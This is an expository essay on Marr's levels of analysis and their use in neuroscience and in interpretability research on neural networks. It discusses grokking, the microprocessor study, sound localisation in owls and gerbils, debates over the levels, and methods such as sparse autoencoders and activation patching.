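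Jones and Love's objection that Bayesian models can fit anything probably does not apply to this formula, despite its three adjustable numbers. The formula held for conditions outside those used to fit it, and the complexities came from compression software, not from the networks' behaviour. The larger limitation is that the experimenters could write down both strategies in advance because they had built the tasks. Nobody can do that for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and they think compressed file size is a crude guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer.

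The result supports Nishihara's second column. Both strategies are functions that many algorithms could compute, so they belong at the top of the column for the finished network. The formula belongs at the top of the column for learning, because it specifies what training should favour and why, but not how training adjusts the weights. The way training adjusts them still matters. The networks followed the ideal path more closely when the experimenters gradually reduced the size of the adjustments, and late in training they moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted. The levels of learning therefore constrain one another, as the levels of vision do. The result also gives Poggio some support, because a theory of learning did predict what the networks computed.

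### Stages of training

In a phenomenon called grokking, a network memorises its training examples and seems to have finished learning, but much later it abruptly begins to answer new cases correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at that point. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered grokking after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

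A preference for simple strategies explains why the learner ends up with the general solution, because by then both solutions fit the training data. It does not explain why the learner memorised first, since a learner that weighed only fit and simplicity should have preferred the general solution all along. The learning algorithm probably explains the order, because step-by-step training finds the memorised solution sooner.

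Other researchers record the order in which abilities appear. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this field, developmental interpretability, as treating training itself as the thing to explain. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words), then longer patterns, some with gaps. It next developed previous-token heads, components that pass each token information about the one before it, and then induction heads. If "Poggio" followed "Marr" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Poggio" the next time "Marr" appears. The researchers detected a fifth stage but could not tell what mainly changed in it.

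This order helps explain the finished mechanism. On the usual account, an induction head attends to a token that followed an earlier "Marr", which it can do only because a previous-token head has already marked each token with the one before it. Here the network's history provides evidence about its algorithm, even though how the network developed and what algorithm it runs are different questions.

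The order of these stages is harder to explain when the training text is ordinary language, because nobody fully knows its statistics. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language whose statistics the researchers control completely. Early in training, the network used only pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols, and only its first layers were active. Later, its middle layers came to encode the deepest hidden structure of the sequence, and the second half of the network refined the prediction step by step.

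Like Wurgaft and colleagues, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains such stages by a competition between fit and complexity, but it measures complexity from the network itself. Roughly, a solution is simple if many changes to the weights leave the error almost unchanged. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and the researchers test its predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. One prediction is that a training example's influence on the network rises to a peak at the transition between stages and then falls.

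### What evolution would mean for a network

Evolution is much harder to apply to artificial systems than learning is. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues adapted Marr's levels to artificial networks and considered Poggio's additions. They concluded that neither the goals and constraints of learning in animals nor the concept of evolution carries over easily, and left the problem to future work.

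Learning has an obvious counterpart in training, although engineers choose the training objective, and researchers disagree about whether that objective is also the network's computational theory. Evolution has two possible counterparts. One is the succession of designs, in which engineers keep the architectures that work and abandon the rest. Unlike natural selection, however, engineers plan ahead, and they can borrow from any earlier design, while animals inherit mostly from their own ancestors.

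Training itself is the other candidate for the counterpart of evolution. It shapes the weights over a long period, and the finished network then learns from the examples in a prompt, much as evolution shaped brains that learn within a lifetime. On this comparison, what Poggio's list would call learning becomes evolution. In the networks of Wurgaft and colleagues, training sets how much weight each strategy gets, and the network then uses the sequence it is given to infer which urn the balls came from. The label matters less than the process here, because the team could analyse both stages as Bayesian inference without deciding which one was evolution.

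## Whether to start from the problem or from the mechanism, 2016–2026

Wurgaft and colleagues knew which strategies to look for in their networks because they had designed the tasks. Neuroscientists have no such list of strategies for the brain, and they disagree about how to make one. Marr advised working out the problem first. In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) gives the usual reasons for each approach. People who start from the problem say that explaining an ability before describing it is like looking for an answer before asking the question. Those who start from the mechanism worry that psychology's list of abilities may itself be wrong, and hope to avoid its mistakes by looking at neural data first.

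### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore record everything in the simulated chip and alter any part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. They ran three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour.

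They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The arithmetic unit does this with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A working method should lead towards this description.

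In one experiment, Jonas and Kording imitated the study of brain damage by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling the rest made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, which that game presumably used while starting up and the others did not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude instead that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

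The other methods also found patterns:

| Method | Result | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | Those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness |
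| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the whole group did not | Recordings from neurons look much the same, though the chip works quite differently |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences between regions | It missed others, such as the effect of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall |
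| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods had found real structure but came nowhere near explaining how the chip works. The resemblance to brain recordings is more worrying, because neuroscientists often treat such rhythms and correlations as clues to what the brain is computing.

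The obvious objection is that a chip is unlike a brain, because engineers designed it and its transistors are uniform and deterministic, whereas neurons are varied, noisy and slow, and work in parallel. Jonas and Kording agreed that generalising requires care, but thought that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. This is a good answer for the analyses of correlations and rhythms. It is weaker for the experiments that disabled transistors, since brains often cope with the loss of a few cells, while more than half of the chip's transistors were necessary for at least one game.

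The chip is also a general-purpose machine. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program in memory, so no transistor could have been specific to either. Pillow describes the brain as a specialised computer that evolved to solve particular problems. If he is right, a neuroscientist who looks for cells devoted to one task has a better chance of finding them. But the chip has specialised parts, such as its adders, and the methods did not reveal how those work either.

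Jonas and Kording's study shows that one set of methods failed, but it leaves open whether Marr's would have succeeded, because they did not try to work out the chip from the top down. They did write that better theories would have helped, since they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. But they also wanted experiments that isolate a single computation and methods of analysis that look for a hierarchy of parts, and neither of these requires starting at the top.

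### Behaviour before circuits

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that in most cases researchers should break a behaviour down into its component processes before looking for its neural basis. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and the same circuit can contribute to different behaviours. An experimenter who abolishes a behaviour by silencing some cells has therefore shown that the cells are necessary for it, but not what they do. They pointed out that researchers often hide this gap with verbs such as "underlies" or "mediates", which add nothing to the finding that the cells were necessary.

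One of their examples is Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose cells that produce dopamine and move slowly. Drugs that raise dopamine help for a while, so the loss of dopamine is a cause of the slowness, but that does not explain why patients slow down. They might move slowly to stay accurate, for example. Behavioural experiments suggested that they have less motivation to move fast, because they weigh the effort of moving differently. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose activity followed the vigour of the animal's movements. Suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous.

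Krakauer and colleagues objected in particular that the behaviours in the microprocessor study were ten-second fragments of games that nobody was playing. They wrote that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study the play itself, including the shapes on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements.

Working out the rules of Donkey Kong would help the engineer copy the game, but probably not understand the chip, because the rules are in the program and a quite different processor could run a game with the same rules. Watching the machine play many games might suggest that it is programmable, but not that it fetches and decodes instructions one by one. Someone who starts from the problem has to pick the right one, which for this chip is running any program it is given.

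In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer told Rutt that the paper's appeal to Marr was mainly about the order of investigation. He could think of few good cases in which someone had worked out an algorithm by starting from neural tissue. He mentioned the roundworm *C. elegans*, much of whose behaviour biologists still cannot explain even though they know every cell in its nervous system and how the cells connect. Krakauer still saw a use for the wiring diagram, which he compared to a library that a researcher can consult after working out what to look up.

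Marr's own early work is an awkward case for this view, because work on the circuit came first and was productive, and work on behaviour later corrected it. Before he proposed the levels, Marr tried to use the connections between cells in the cerebellum to infer how it learns. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who followed him have made considerable progress in explaining how the cerebellum learns from errors. They add that later behavioural experiments showed that people adapt to a disturbance through several learning processes, even though the combined result can look like a single one.

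### Locating a sound

Both sides cite an example from hearing. A sound from the left reaches the left ear before the right. The largest possible delay depends on the size of the head, and *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons* (2024) gives it as about 0.75 milliseconds for people and 0.13 for gerbils. As a rough approximation for a person,

$$\Delta t = 0.75\,\sin\theta\ \text{milliseconds}$$

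where $\theta$ is the angle of the sound from straight ahead. A sound 30 degrees to the left then reaches the left ear 0.375 milliseconds early.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. It has a row of cells, each with one fibre from the left ear and one from the right. A cell fires most when signals from both ears reach it together. The fibres vary in length, so they delay the signals by different amounts. When a sound from 30 degrees to the left reaches the left ear 0.375 milliseconds early, the most active cell is the one whose left fibre takes 0.375 milliseconds longer than its right fibre, because the extra delay cancels out the early arrival. The position of that cell in the row gives the direction of the sound.

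Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found fibres arranged in this way in the brainstem of the barn owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anatomy and recordings alone would have led to such a complete explanation. They are probably right, since Carr and Konishi knew from Jeffress's model what arrangement to look for.

In mammals, anatomists have not found the same orderly delay lines, and many cells respond best to delays that the animal's head cannot produce. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, counted how often this happened at low frequencies. The best delay was out of range in 86 per cent of cases for kangaroo rats, 82 per cent for gerbils, and 73 per cent for both guinea pigs and cats. These cells would be useless in Jeffress's scheme, since no sound in the open air could make them the most active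 in the row.

They make sense if the brain reads them differently. Encke and Dietz (2022) state in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* that the best delays in each half of a mammal's brain cluster around an eighth of a cycle of the sound wave. A 750-hertz tone has a cycle of 1.33 milliseconds, so an eighth of a cycle is 0.167 milliseconds, more than a gerbil's head allows. No real sound brings these cells to their peak, but their activity changes steeply as the sound moves from side to side, so the brain can find the direction by comparing its two halves. Suppose the activity of each half follows a cosine curve that reaches zero at its lowest point. The halves are then equally active for a sound straight ahead, and when a gerbil hears the tone directly from one side, one half is about 1.7 times as active as the other.

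Theorists then worked out when each arrangement is best. *Microseconds Matter* (2010) points out that most low-frequency cells respond to a wide range of delays, so the slope of a cell's response is more informative than its peak. The theory that Harper and colleagues tested predicts two broad channels for small heads and low frequencies, and something like Jeffress's row of cells for large heads and high frequencies. Recordings from five mammals mostly agreed with it, though there were too few from guinea pigs and cats to test the prediction at the highest frequencies. The evidence from birds fits too. In *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis* (2015), Palanca-Castan and Köppl note that support for Jeffress's model came from owl cells tuned above 3 kilohertz and chicken cells above 1 kilohertz.

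The question is still open. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, reports that mammalian cells are generally accepted as coincidence detectors but that the source of their internal delays remains in dispute. Models like Jeffress's also remained popular for human hearing because they predicted experimental results better. Encke and Dietz built a two-channel model and applied it to eight studies, most of which measured how well people detect a tone in noise. The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation when they fitted its settings to each study separately, and 93 per cent when they used one set of values for all eight.

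Jeffress was therefore right about the problem and, for owls at high frequencies, about the algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues count the gerbil as a case of multiple realisation, and it is a better one than Marr's pair of stereo algorithms because two real animals solve the same problem differently. But the ability to locate a sound does not show which algorithm an animal uses. Researchers had to record from mammalian cells to learn that Jeffress's scheme did not fit them, and the theory of the best code explained the mismatch only after those recordings.

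### Recognising an object

Pillow accepts that starting from the problem worked for locating sounds, but says this is because it is easy to write down how the delay between the ears depends on direction. For object recognition, it is hard even to state the function that takes an image of a dog to the word "dog". Marr's theory went from edges and blobs to a 2½-D sketch of visible surfaces, and then to the three-dimensional shapes of objects. Pillow calls the early stages of this theory dead ends for computer vision. Programs that learn from large collections of images have since overtaken Marr's approach.

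This is strong evidence against Marr's theory of vision, but weaker evidence against his advice about where to start. The engineers whose programs won started with a task, such as labelling photographs, rather than with recordings from neurons, and let training find a function that performed it. Their layered networks drew partly on earlier recordings from the visual cortex, which had suggested that cells combine simple patterns into more complex ones. But the engineers needed neither a theory of recognition nor a detailed map of the brain. Their success shows, as Poggio had already noticed, that people can build a system that solves a problem before anyone understands how to solve it.

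Pillow's other examples come from neuroscience. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places that form a triangular grid across the floor. In hippocampal replay, cells that fired in sequence while an animal ran along a path fire again in the same order while it rests. Pillow says nobody had anticipated either discovery by thinking about the problem the brain has to solve.

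Grid cells are a good counterexample to Marr, but they don't show that behaviour is irrelevant. Experimenters found the grid pattern by recording from rats as they moved about and plotting each cell's firing against the rat's position. They had to know that position might matter, but not why a grid would be useful to a brain. Theorists could take up that question once the cells had been found.

Marr's claim that the computational level is the most important can therefore be true even where his advice to start there is wrong. A full explanation of grid cells has to include what they are for, although that part came later. Starting with the problem has worked best where someone could state the problem precisely and think of a few ways to solve it. Where nobody could, researchers sometimes found things in recordings that no theorist had thought of. The evidence does not support a stronger rule,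 because both sides argue from chosen examples, and neither Pillow nor Krakauer and colleagues counted how often each way of starting had failed.

### Neural networks without a prior theory

Interpretability researchers have the kind of access to a network that Jonas and Kording had to their chip. Some began at the top, choosing a concept that people understand and looking for the part of a network that represents it. This can mislead, because a different mechanism may produce the same observation. For this reason, according to Vilas and colleagues, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted mechanistic interpretability to study models "without a priori theories". Researchers would divide a network into its smallest parts, observe and disturb them, and work upwards until they could explain what the whole network does.

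Vilas and colleagues reply that this approach has assumptions too. Researchers have to choose which parts to examine, which inputs to try and which behaviours to measure, and then interpret the results. Some assumed, for example, that single neurons would represent features that people can understand. Later work suggested that a network may represent a feature as a direction in its activations, which involves many neurons at once, and that features can overlap. Describing the network neuron by neuron therefore divided it up in the wrong way. Vilas and colleagues also caution that methods developed on small networks may not work on large ones.

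This is a strong reply if Olah meant that researchers can do without any assumptions. He may have meant only that they should not decide in advance which concepts a network uses. That advice is sensible and compatible with a theory about what the network's parts are. The case of neurons and directions gives him some support, because researchers changed their minds about the parts after looking inside networks.

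A more practical difficulty is the size of the search. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A circuit could include any of the 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, combinations of these heads. A search over this many possibilities is not necessarily hard. A list of 1,000 items has far more possible orders, yet a good method sorts it quickly. The difficulty of finding a circuit depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

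In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the problem of finding circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. They proved that many versions of the problem cannot be solved efficiently, on the standard assumption that certain famous problems in computer science have no fast solution. Accepting an approximate answer often did not help. They also found some more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

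These proofs concern the worst case. A method can fail on some unusual network and still work on the ones that training produces, so the results do not show that interpretability is hopeless. They do give a reason to start with a hypothesis about the computation, because there are too many possible circuits to find the right one without some idea of what it computes. Testing whether one proposed set of heads reproduces a behaviour on 1,000 examples takes only 1,000 runs of the reduced network. Churchland and colleagues had used a similar argument for starting from the mechanism, since they thought there were too many possible computations to find the brain's without looking at the brain.

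Vilas and colleagues want researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and suggest testing methods on systems whose design is known. The microprocessor was one such system. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and others released in 2023, creates such systems for interpretability research by turning a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Because researchers know the program, they can tell when a method fails to recover it from the weights and look for the reason.

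Compiled networks have the same weakness as the chip because people designed them. Their weights are much tidier than those training produces, so a method could pass this test and fail on an ordinary model. Other researchers have reduced the problem by training networks to contain a circuit chosen in advance, which makes the weights more realistic. Such networks could also provide the comparison missing from the microprocessor study if two teams examined the same network with the same tools, but only one team knew what problem the network solves.

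## Whether the three-way division is useful at all, 2019–2026

In September 2019, at a symposium in Cambridge on Marr's legacy, the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated whether his three levels help researchers study the brain. The *Journal of Physiology* published their arguments in 2024. Lengyel defended the levels in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024), and Pillow argued against them. Each then answered the other in a one-page rebuttal, Lengyel's *Crosstalk rebuttal* (2024) and Pillow's *CrossTalk rebuttal* (2024).

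Pillow used to admire the levels. He taught them in summer courses and tried for many years to describe his own research in their terms. He wrote his article in reaction to what he considers too much enthusiasm for them, and he quotes a 2017 tweet proposing a conference drinking game, with a shot for every talk that opened with Marr's levels. He is probably in a minority, since van Bree reports widespread agreement that the framework is valuable. In his conclusion, which is milder than his title, he grants that the levels have some value but wants neuroscientists to stop using them as their default framework.

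Lengyel thinks the levels are still valuable nearly 40 years after *Vision*, but he does not defend everything Marr said about them. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, cite him for the view that researchers can contribute significantly at any one level, and that no level ranks above the others as a source of knowledge. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a University of Basel course website, describe his approach as pluralistic and building on Marr's original insight.

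Lengyel's version answers Pillow's complaint that Marr favoured the computational level well, because it keeps the three levels without ranking them. Pillow also observes that talks which begin with Marr almost always go on to argue for the computational approach, and that talks about anatomy rarely mention him. That is a fair criticism of the speakers, but Lengyel's version doesn't support their preference. However, researchers could use Marr's ranking to decide where to begin, and without it the scheme is only a list of three things to find out. Pillow's remaining objection is that this list is arbitrary and incomplete.

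Pillow argues that the division is arbitrary because other theorists have proposed two, four or seven levels. This shows that the number three isn't special, which Poggio had already accepted, but an arbitrary division can still be useful. The charge of incompleteness is more serious. Much of neuroscience describes data. For example, a model might predict when a neuron will fire from the picture on a screen, without any account of what the neuron is for, what algorithm it belongs to or how its membrane works. Marr deliberately left such models out because he thought that describing cells did not explain them. The omission is reasonable in a list of what a full explanation must contain, but it is a gap in a classification of research, which is how Pillow judges the levels.

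### Where a recurrent network belongs

Pillow's main example is the recurrent neural network, which many neuroscientists now use to study how brains compute. Such a network feeds its activations back into itself, so its state depends on its state a moment earlier:

$$h_t=f(W h_{t-1}+U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step *t*, $h_t$ is the list of activations, *W* and *U* are weights, and *f* is a simple function applied to each unit. Suppose that researchers train a network of this kind to report which way a rat is facing, given each turn of its head. If the rat starts out facing north and turns 30 degrees right, 10 left and 40 right, the correct answer is 60 degrees east of north. The researchers could present their study in three ways:

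- **Computational:** the network shows what the task requires, because a system trained to keep track of its heading learns to add up the turns.
- **Algorithmic:** the network shows how a rat might do it, for example with a patch of activity that moves round a ring of units as the head turns.
- **Implementation:** the units stand for neurons and the weights for the connections between them.

Pillow thinks one could plausibly place recurrent networks at any of Marr's three levels. He cites Samuel Ritter and colleagues (2017) as placing them at the computational level, but believes Marr would have disagreed, because Marr objected to treating a program that performs a task as a theory of the task. In Pillow's experience, debates about which level a model belongs to produce no meaningful answers.

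One reply is that the levels sort questions rather than models. Mace and colleagues define levels of analysis this way, as different perspectives, questions and methods for studying the same thing. The network then has no level, but each of the three claims about it does, and different evidence would count against each one. The first claim would be wrong if other networks learned the task without adding up the turns. Recordings from rats would count against the second if they showed no such ring. For example, a rat might keep a single running total, which would reach 3,600 degrees after ten full turns to the right, whereas activity on a ring would be back where it started. The third depends on whether anatomists can find the connections.

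A recent dispute about symbols shows that the choice of level can matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated symbols as part of the algorithm of thought and neural networks as its implementation. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) move both up a level. They use symbolic systems such as logic and grammar at the computational level, to describe the problems people have to solve, and neural networks at the algorithmic level, to describe how people solve them.

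They present this as a way to resolve the old debate, but it concedes little to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose claim was about the process of thinking itself. The two positions also lead to different expectations about mistakes. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but the reasoning is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note that both people and language models let what they know about the world interfere with such judgments. If logic describes only the problem, a network that approximates it can be expected to make these errors, whereas the view that people think by following logical rules needs some other explanation for them.

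A defender of symbolic models can supply that explanation, for instance by pointing to limited memory or attention. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues also leave open how far the networks carry out symbolic procedures internally, but they report that on some problems, networks trained to learn many small tasks match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. Deciding which level a theory belongs to was useful here because it changed what the theory had to predict.

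The three-way division is much less useful when researchers keep changing which level their claims are about. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* accuses supporters of the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference of doing this. It says they appeal to the computational level to avoid committing themselves about neurons, then assume without demonstrating it that the brain carries out Bayesian updating, and it calls Marr's framework their "rhetorical escape hatch". That is a reasonable complaint about how people use the levels but a poor reason to abandon them, because the critic needs the levels to identify the switch.

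### What, how and why

Pillow would rather sort models into two kinds. Descriptive models capture statistical patterns in data, and normative models show what a system should do to achieve a goal as well as possible. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, add mechanistic models and match each of the three kinds to a question. They illustrate the scheme with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place:

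- **What is the phenomenon?** A descriptive model relates a cell's firing to the animal's position by an equation.
- **How does it arise?** A mechanistic model shows how the cell's inputs, its connections and the processes inside it produce the firing.
- **Why does it exist?** A normative model starts from a goal, such as finding the way, for which the animal needs to encode its position.

Researchers can ask these questions at any scale. A mechanistic model explains something in terms of smaller or less abstract parts, and a normative model explains it in terms of a more abstract goal. Levenstein and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect one hierarchy of levels to suit every problem. They treat Marr's three levels as one useful way of deciding how much detail to leave out.

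Recurrent networks are as hard to classify in this scheme as in Marr's. A network fitted to recordings is descriptive, one trained to do a task well can serve as a normative model, and one whose units stand for neurons is mechanistic. Much older models are also hard to classify. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the action potential are now a standard example of a mechanistic model, but Hodgkin and Huxley originally offered part of the model as an empirical description of changes in the membrane's permeability over time. Levenstein and colleagues accept this and classify a model by the problem it is used to solve. If that answer works for their scheme, it also works for Marr's, so Pillow's objection gives no reason to prefer his own categories.

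It is better to compare the schemes by what a researcher notices when using each one. Levenstein and colleagues mention a suitable case, early models of head-direction cells. These cells fire most when an animal's head points in a particular direction, and a graph of a cell's firing against direction is called its tuning curve. Theorists modelled them with attractor networks, which are recurrent networks that settle into self-sustaining patterns of activity, as in Seung's model of the neural integrator. The table sorts the parts of such a study.

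| Part of the study | Marr's levels | What, how or why |
|---|---|---|
| The cells' tuning curves | No level; they are evidence | What |
| The system adds up turns to get the heading | Computational | What, described more abstractly |
| An animal needs its heading to find its way | Computational | Why |
| A pattern of activity stores the heading and moves with each turn | Algorithmic | How |
| Connections between the cells sustain the pattern | Implementation | How |

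The models ran into difficulty because they required recurrent connections that the anatomical evidence did not support. For someone working with Marr's levels, this is a problem with the implementation. The same algorithm can run on different hardware, so an obvious next step is to look for another arrangement of cells that could sustain the pattern, perhaps in a different part of the brain. Someone asking what, how and why would also have reason to check the description that the models were supposed to explain.

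According to Levenstein and colleagues, researchers reanalysed the tuning curves and found them more complicated than the original reports had suggested. The new curves matched those of the model without the recurrent connections. Marr's scheme does not include the description of the data, so a researcher who relied on the scheme alone could easily take the tuning curves for granted, although nothing in it rules out reanalysing them.

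Marr's three-way division is more useful than one with a single "how" level when two animals do the same thing by different methods, as barn owls and gerbils seem to when they locate sounds. A single level would group the difference in method with any differences between the animals' cells. Marr's scheme separates them, and a researcher building a hearing aid based on one animal's method would need to know how the methods differ but could ignore most of the differences between cells.

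Answers to the why question, like theories at Marr's computational level, can be hard to refute. Levenstein and colleagues describe studies in which animals or people looking for rewards stayed too long at each site to be maximising their total reward. Theorists could still treat the behaviour as optimal by adding a further cost to the model, which they later identified as regret, the extra cost of a loss that is one's own fault. Levenstein and colleagues count this as a virtue of normative models, because a model's failure can reveal a goal that nobody had considered. But adding costs to fit the behaviour can also make a theory impossible to refute, as Jones and Love had complained about Bayesian models, unless other experiments find separate evidence of regret.

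### Constraints and model selection

The philosopher David Danks proposed in 2013 to replace levels with dimensions and constraints. A researcher would place a theory on several scales, rather than at one of three levels, and ask how it limits other theories. For a model of the rat's heading, one scale could be how literally to take the units as neurons, and another how closely the model should match the rat's errors. This would record a modeller's commitments more exactly than a label such as "algorithmic". But it would give up the main practical advantage of Marr's list, which is short enough that a reader can see at a glance what a theory has left out.

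Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, keeps the idea of levels but sees no reason to fix their number. He notes, as Churchland and colleagues had, that Marr put all of neuroscience into a single implementation level. Love prefers to divide a mechanism into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, for as long as it helps. For example, the brakes are part of a car and are also a mechanism with parts of their own.

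Love also describes how theories at different levels constrain one another. A researcher who knows that a program sorts lists can narrow down its algorithm by timing it on lists of different lengths. Doubling a long list roughly quadruples the time for a method that compares every pair, but only slightly more than doubles it for one that merges short sorted lists. Evidence from lower levels can also help, but only to choose between existing ideas. Brain scans supported the exemplar model of categories over the prototype model, but Love says nobody could have got either idea from the scans alone.

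Love mainly criticises the habit of calling models "biologically plausible". He says that early connectionist models were considered plausible although most had not been linked to brain data, while critics called the ACT-R architecture implausible even though researchers had used it to interpret brain scans. Love wants scientists instead to name the data they care about and then use model selection, which favours models that fit those data without also allowing many results that never occur. Suppose one model allows four patterns of results and another allows twenty, and each model assigns equal probability to every pattern it allows. A pattern that both allow has a probability of 1/4 under the first model and 1/20 under the second, so observing it favours the first model by five to one.

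Model selection would end many arguments about plausibility, but it helps less with arguments about levels. One model of object recognition may fit recordings from the visual cortex, while another has a learning rule based on the anatomy of real neurons. Researchers cannot choose between them until they decide how much each kind of evidence matters. Love admits that choosing the data is a bit like choosing a level of analysis. Model selection also cannot replace asking why a system does what it does, since two models of the rat's brain might fit every recording equally well without explaining why the rat needs to know its heading.

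### Doubts about levels in general

Some philosophers object to the whole idea of levels. Mace and colleagues, who write about engrams, the physical traces that memories are supposed to leave in the brain, cite Angela Potochnik for good reasons to doubt that levels correspond to anything real or even give scientists a useful framework. They themselves object to picturing the brain as a neat stack, with molecules inside cells, cells inside circuits and circuits inside regions. A neuron can belong to two circuits at once, neither of which is part of the other, so the circuits have no fixed order and no level is the fundamental one.

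This is a strong objection to levels of organisation, but Marr's levels do not depend on such a stack. A researcher can ask what a system computes, what procedure it uses and what parts carry it out, even if some of those parts also belong to other systems. Mace and colleagues seem to agree, since they call Marr's levels "largely useful" in the same article.

They use the distinction against scientists such as John Bickle, who hope to explain memory entirely by cells and molecules. They argue that these scientists treat Marr's implementation level as if it were the lowest level of organisation, but a theorist can choose any scale as the implementation, including a large network of cells. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, lets experimenters test whether particular cells help to produce a memory, but experiments on larger groups of neurons may better show what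 the cells compute.

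## Marr's levels in interpretability research, 2020–2026

Researchers can intervene on artificial networks far more precisely than optogenetics allows in an animal. They can set any activation to a chosen value and rerun the network on the same input. Several groups have proposed organising this work by Marr's levels, but they place the same methods at different levels. Their disagreements are a good test of Pillow's claim that the levels are arbitrary.

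### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an ear in a picture or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a text. Single units are a poor guide to features, because a unit often responds to several unrelated things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a likely reason, the superposition hypothesis. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features than the layer has units. The features then interfere with one another, but only a little as long as few of them are present at once.

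One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe can find only what a researcher thinks of looking for, and the network may make no use of the information it finds. A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each pattern of activations *x* from a large dictionary of directions:

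$$x\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training keeps most $f_i$ at zero for any one input. Researchers then have to work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Templeton and others, who trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features, found one that was active for images of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text about it in many languages. When they strengthened it, the language model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. Davies and Khakzar wonder how many of the millions of other features have such a clear meaning.

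A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, such as the heads that let a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. In a knockout, they replace the circuit's output with zero or, better, with its average over many inputs, because later parts of the network may rely on that average. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model predicts "ley" next, and given "Thus, the argument must be val", it predicts "id". If an induction circuit is responsible for "ley", copying its output from the first run into the second should change the prediction from "id" to "ley".

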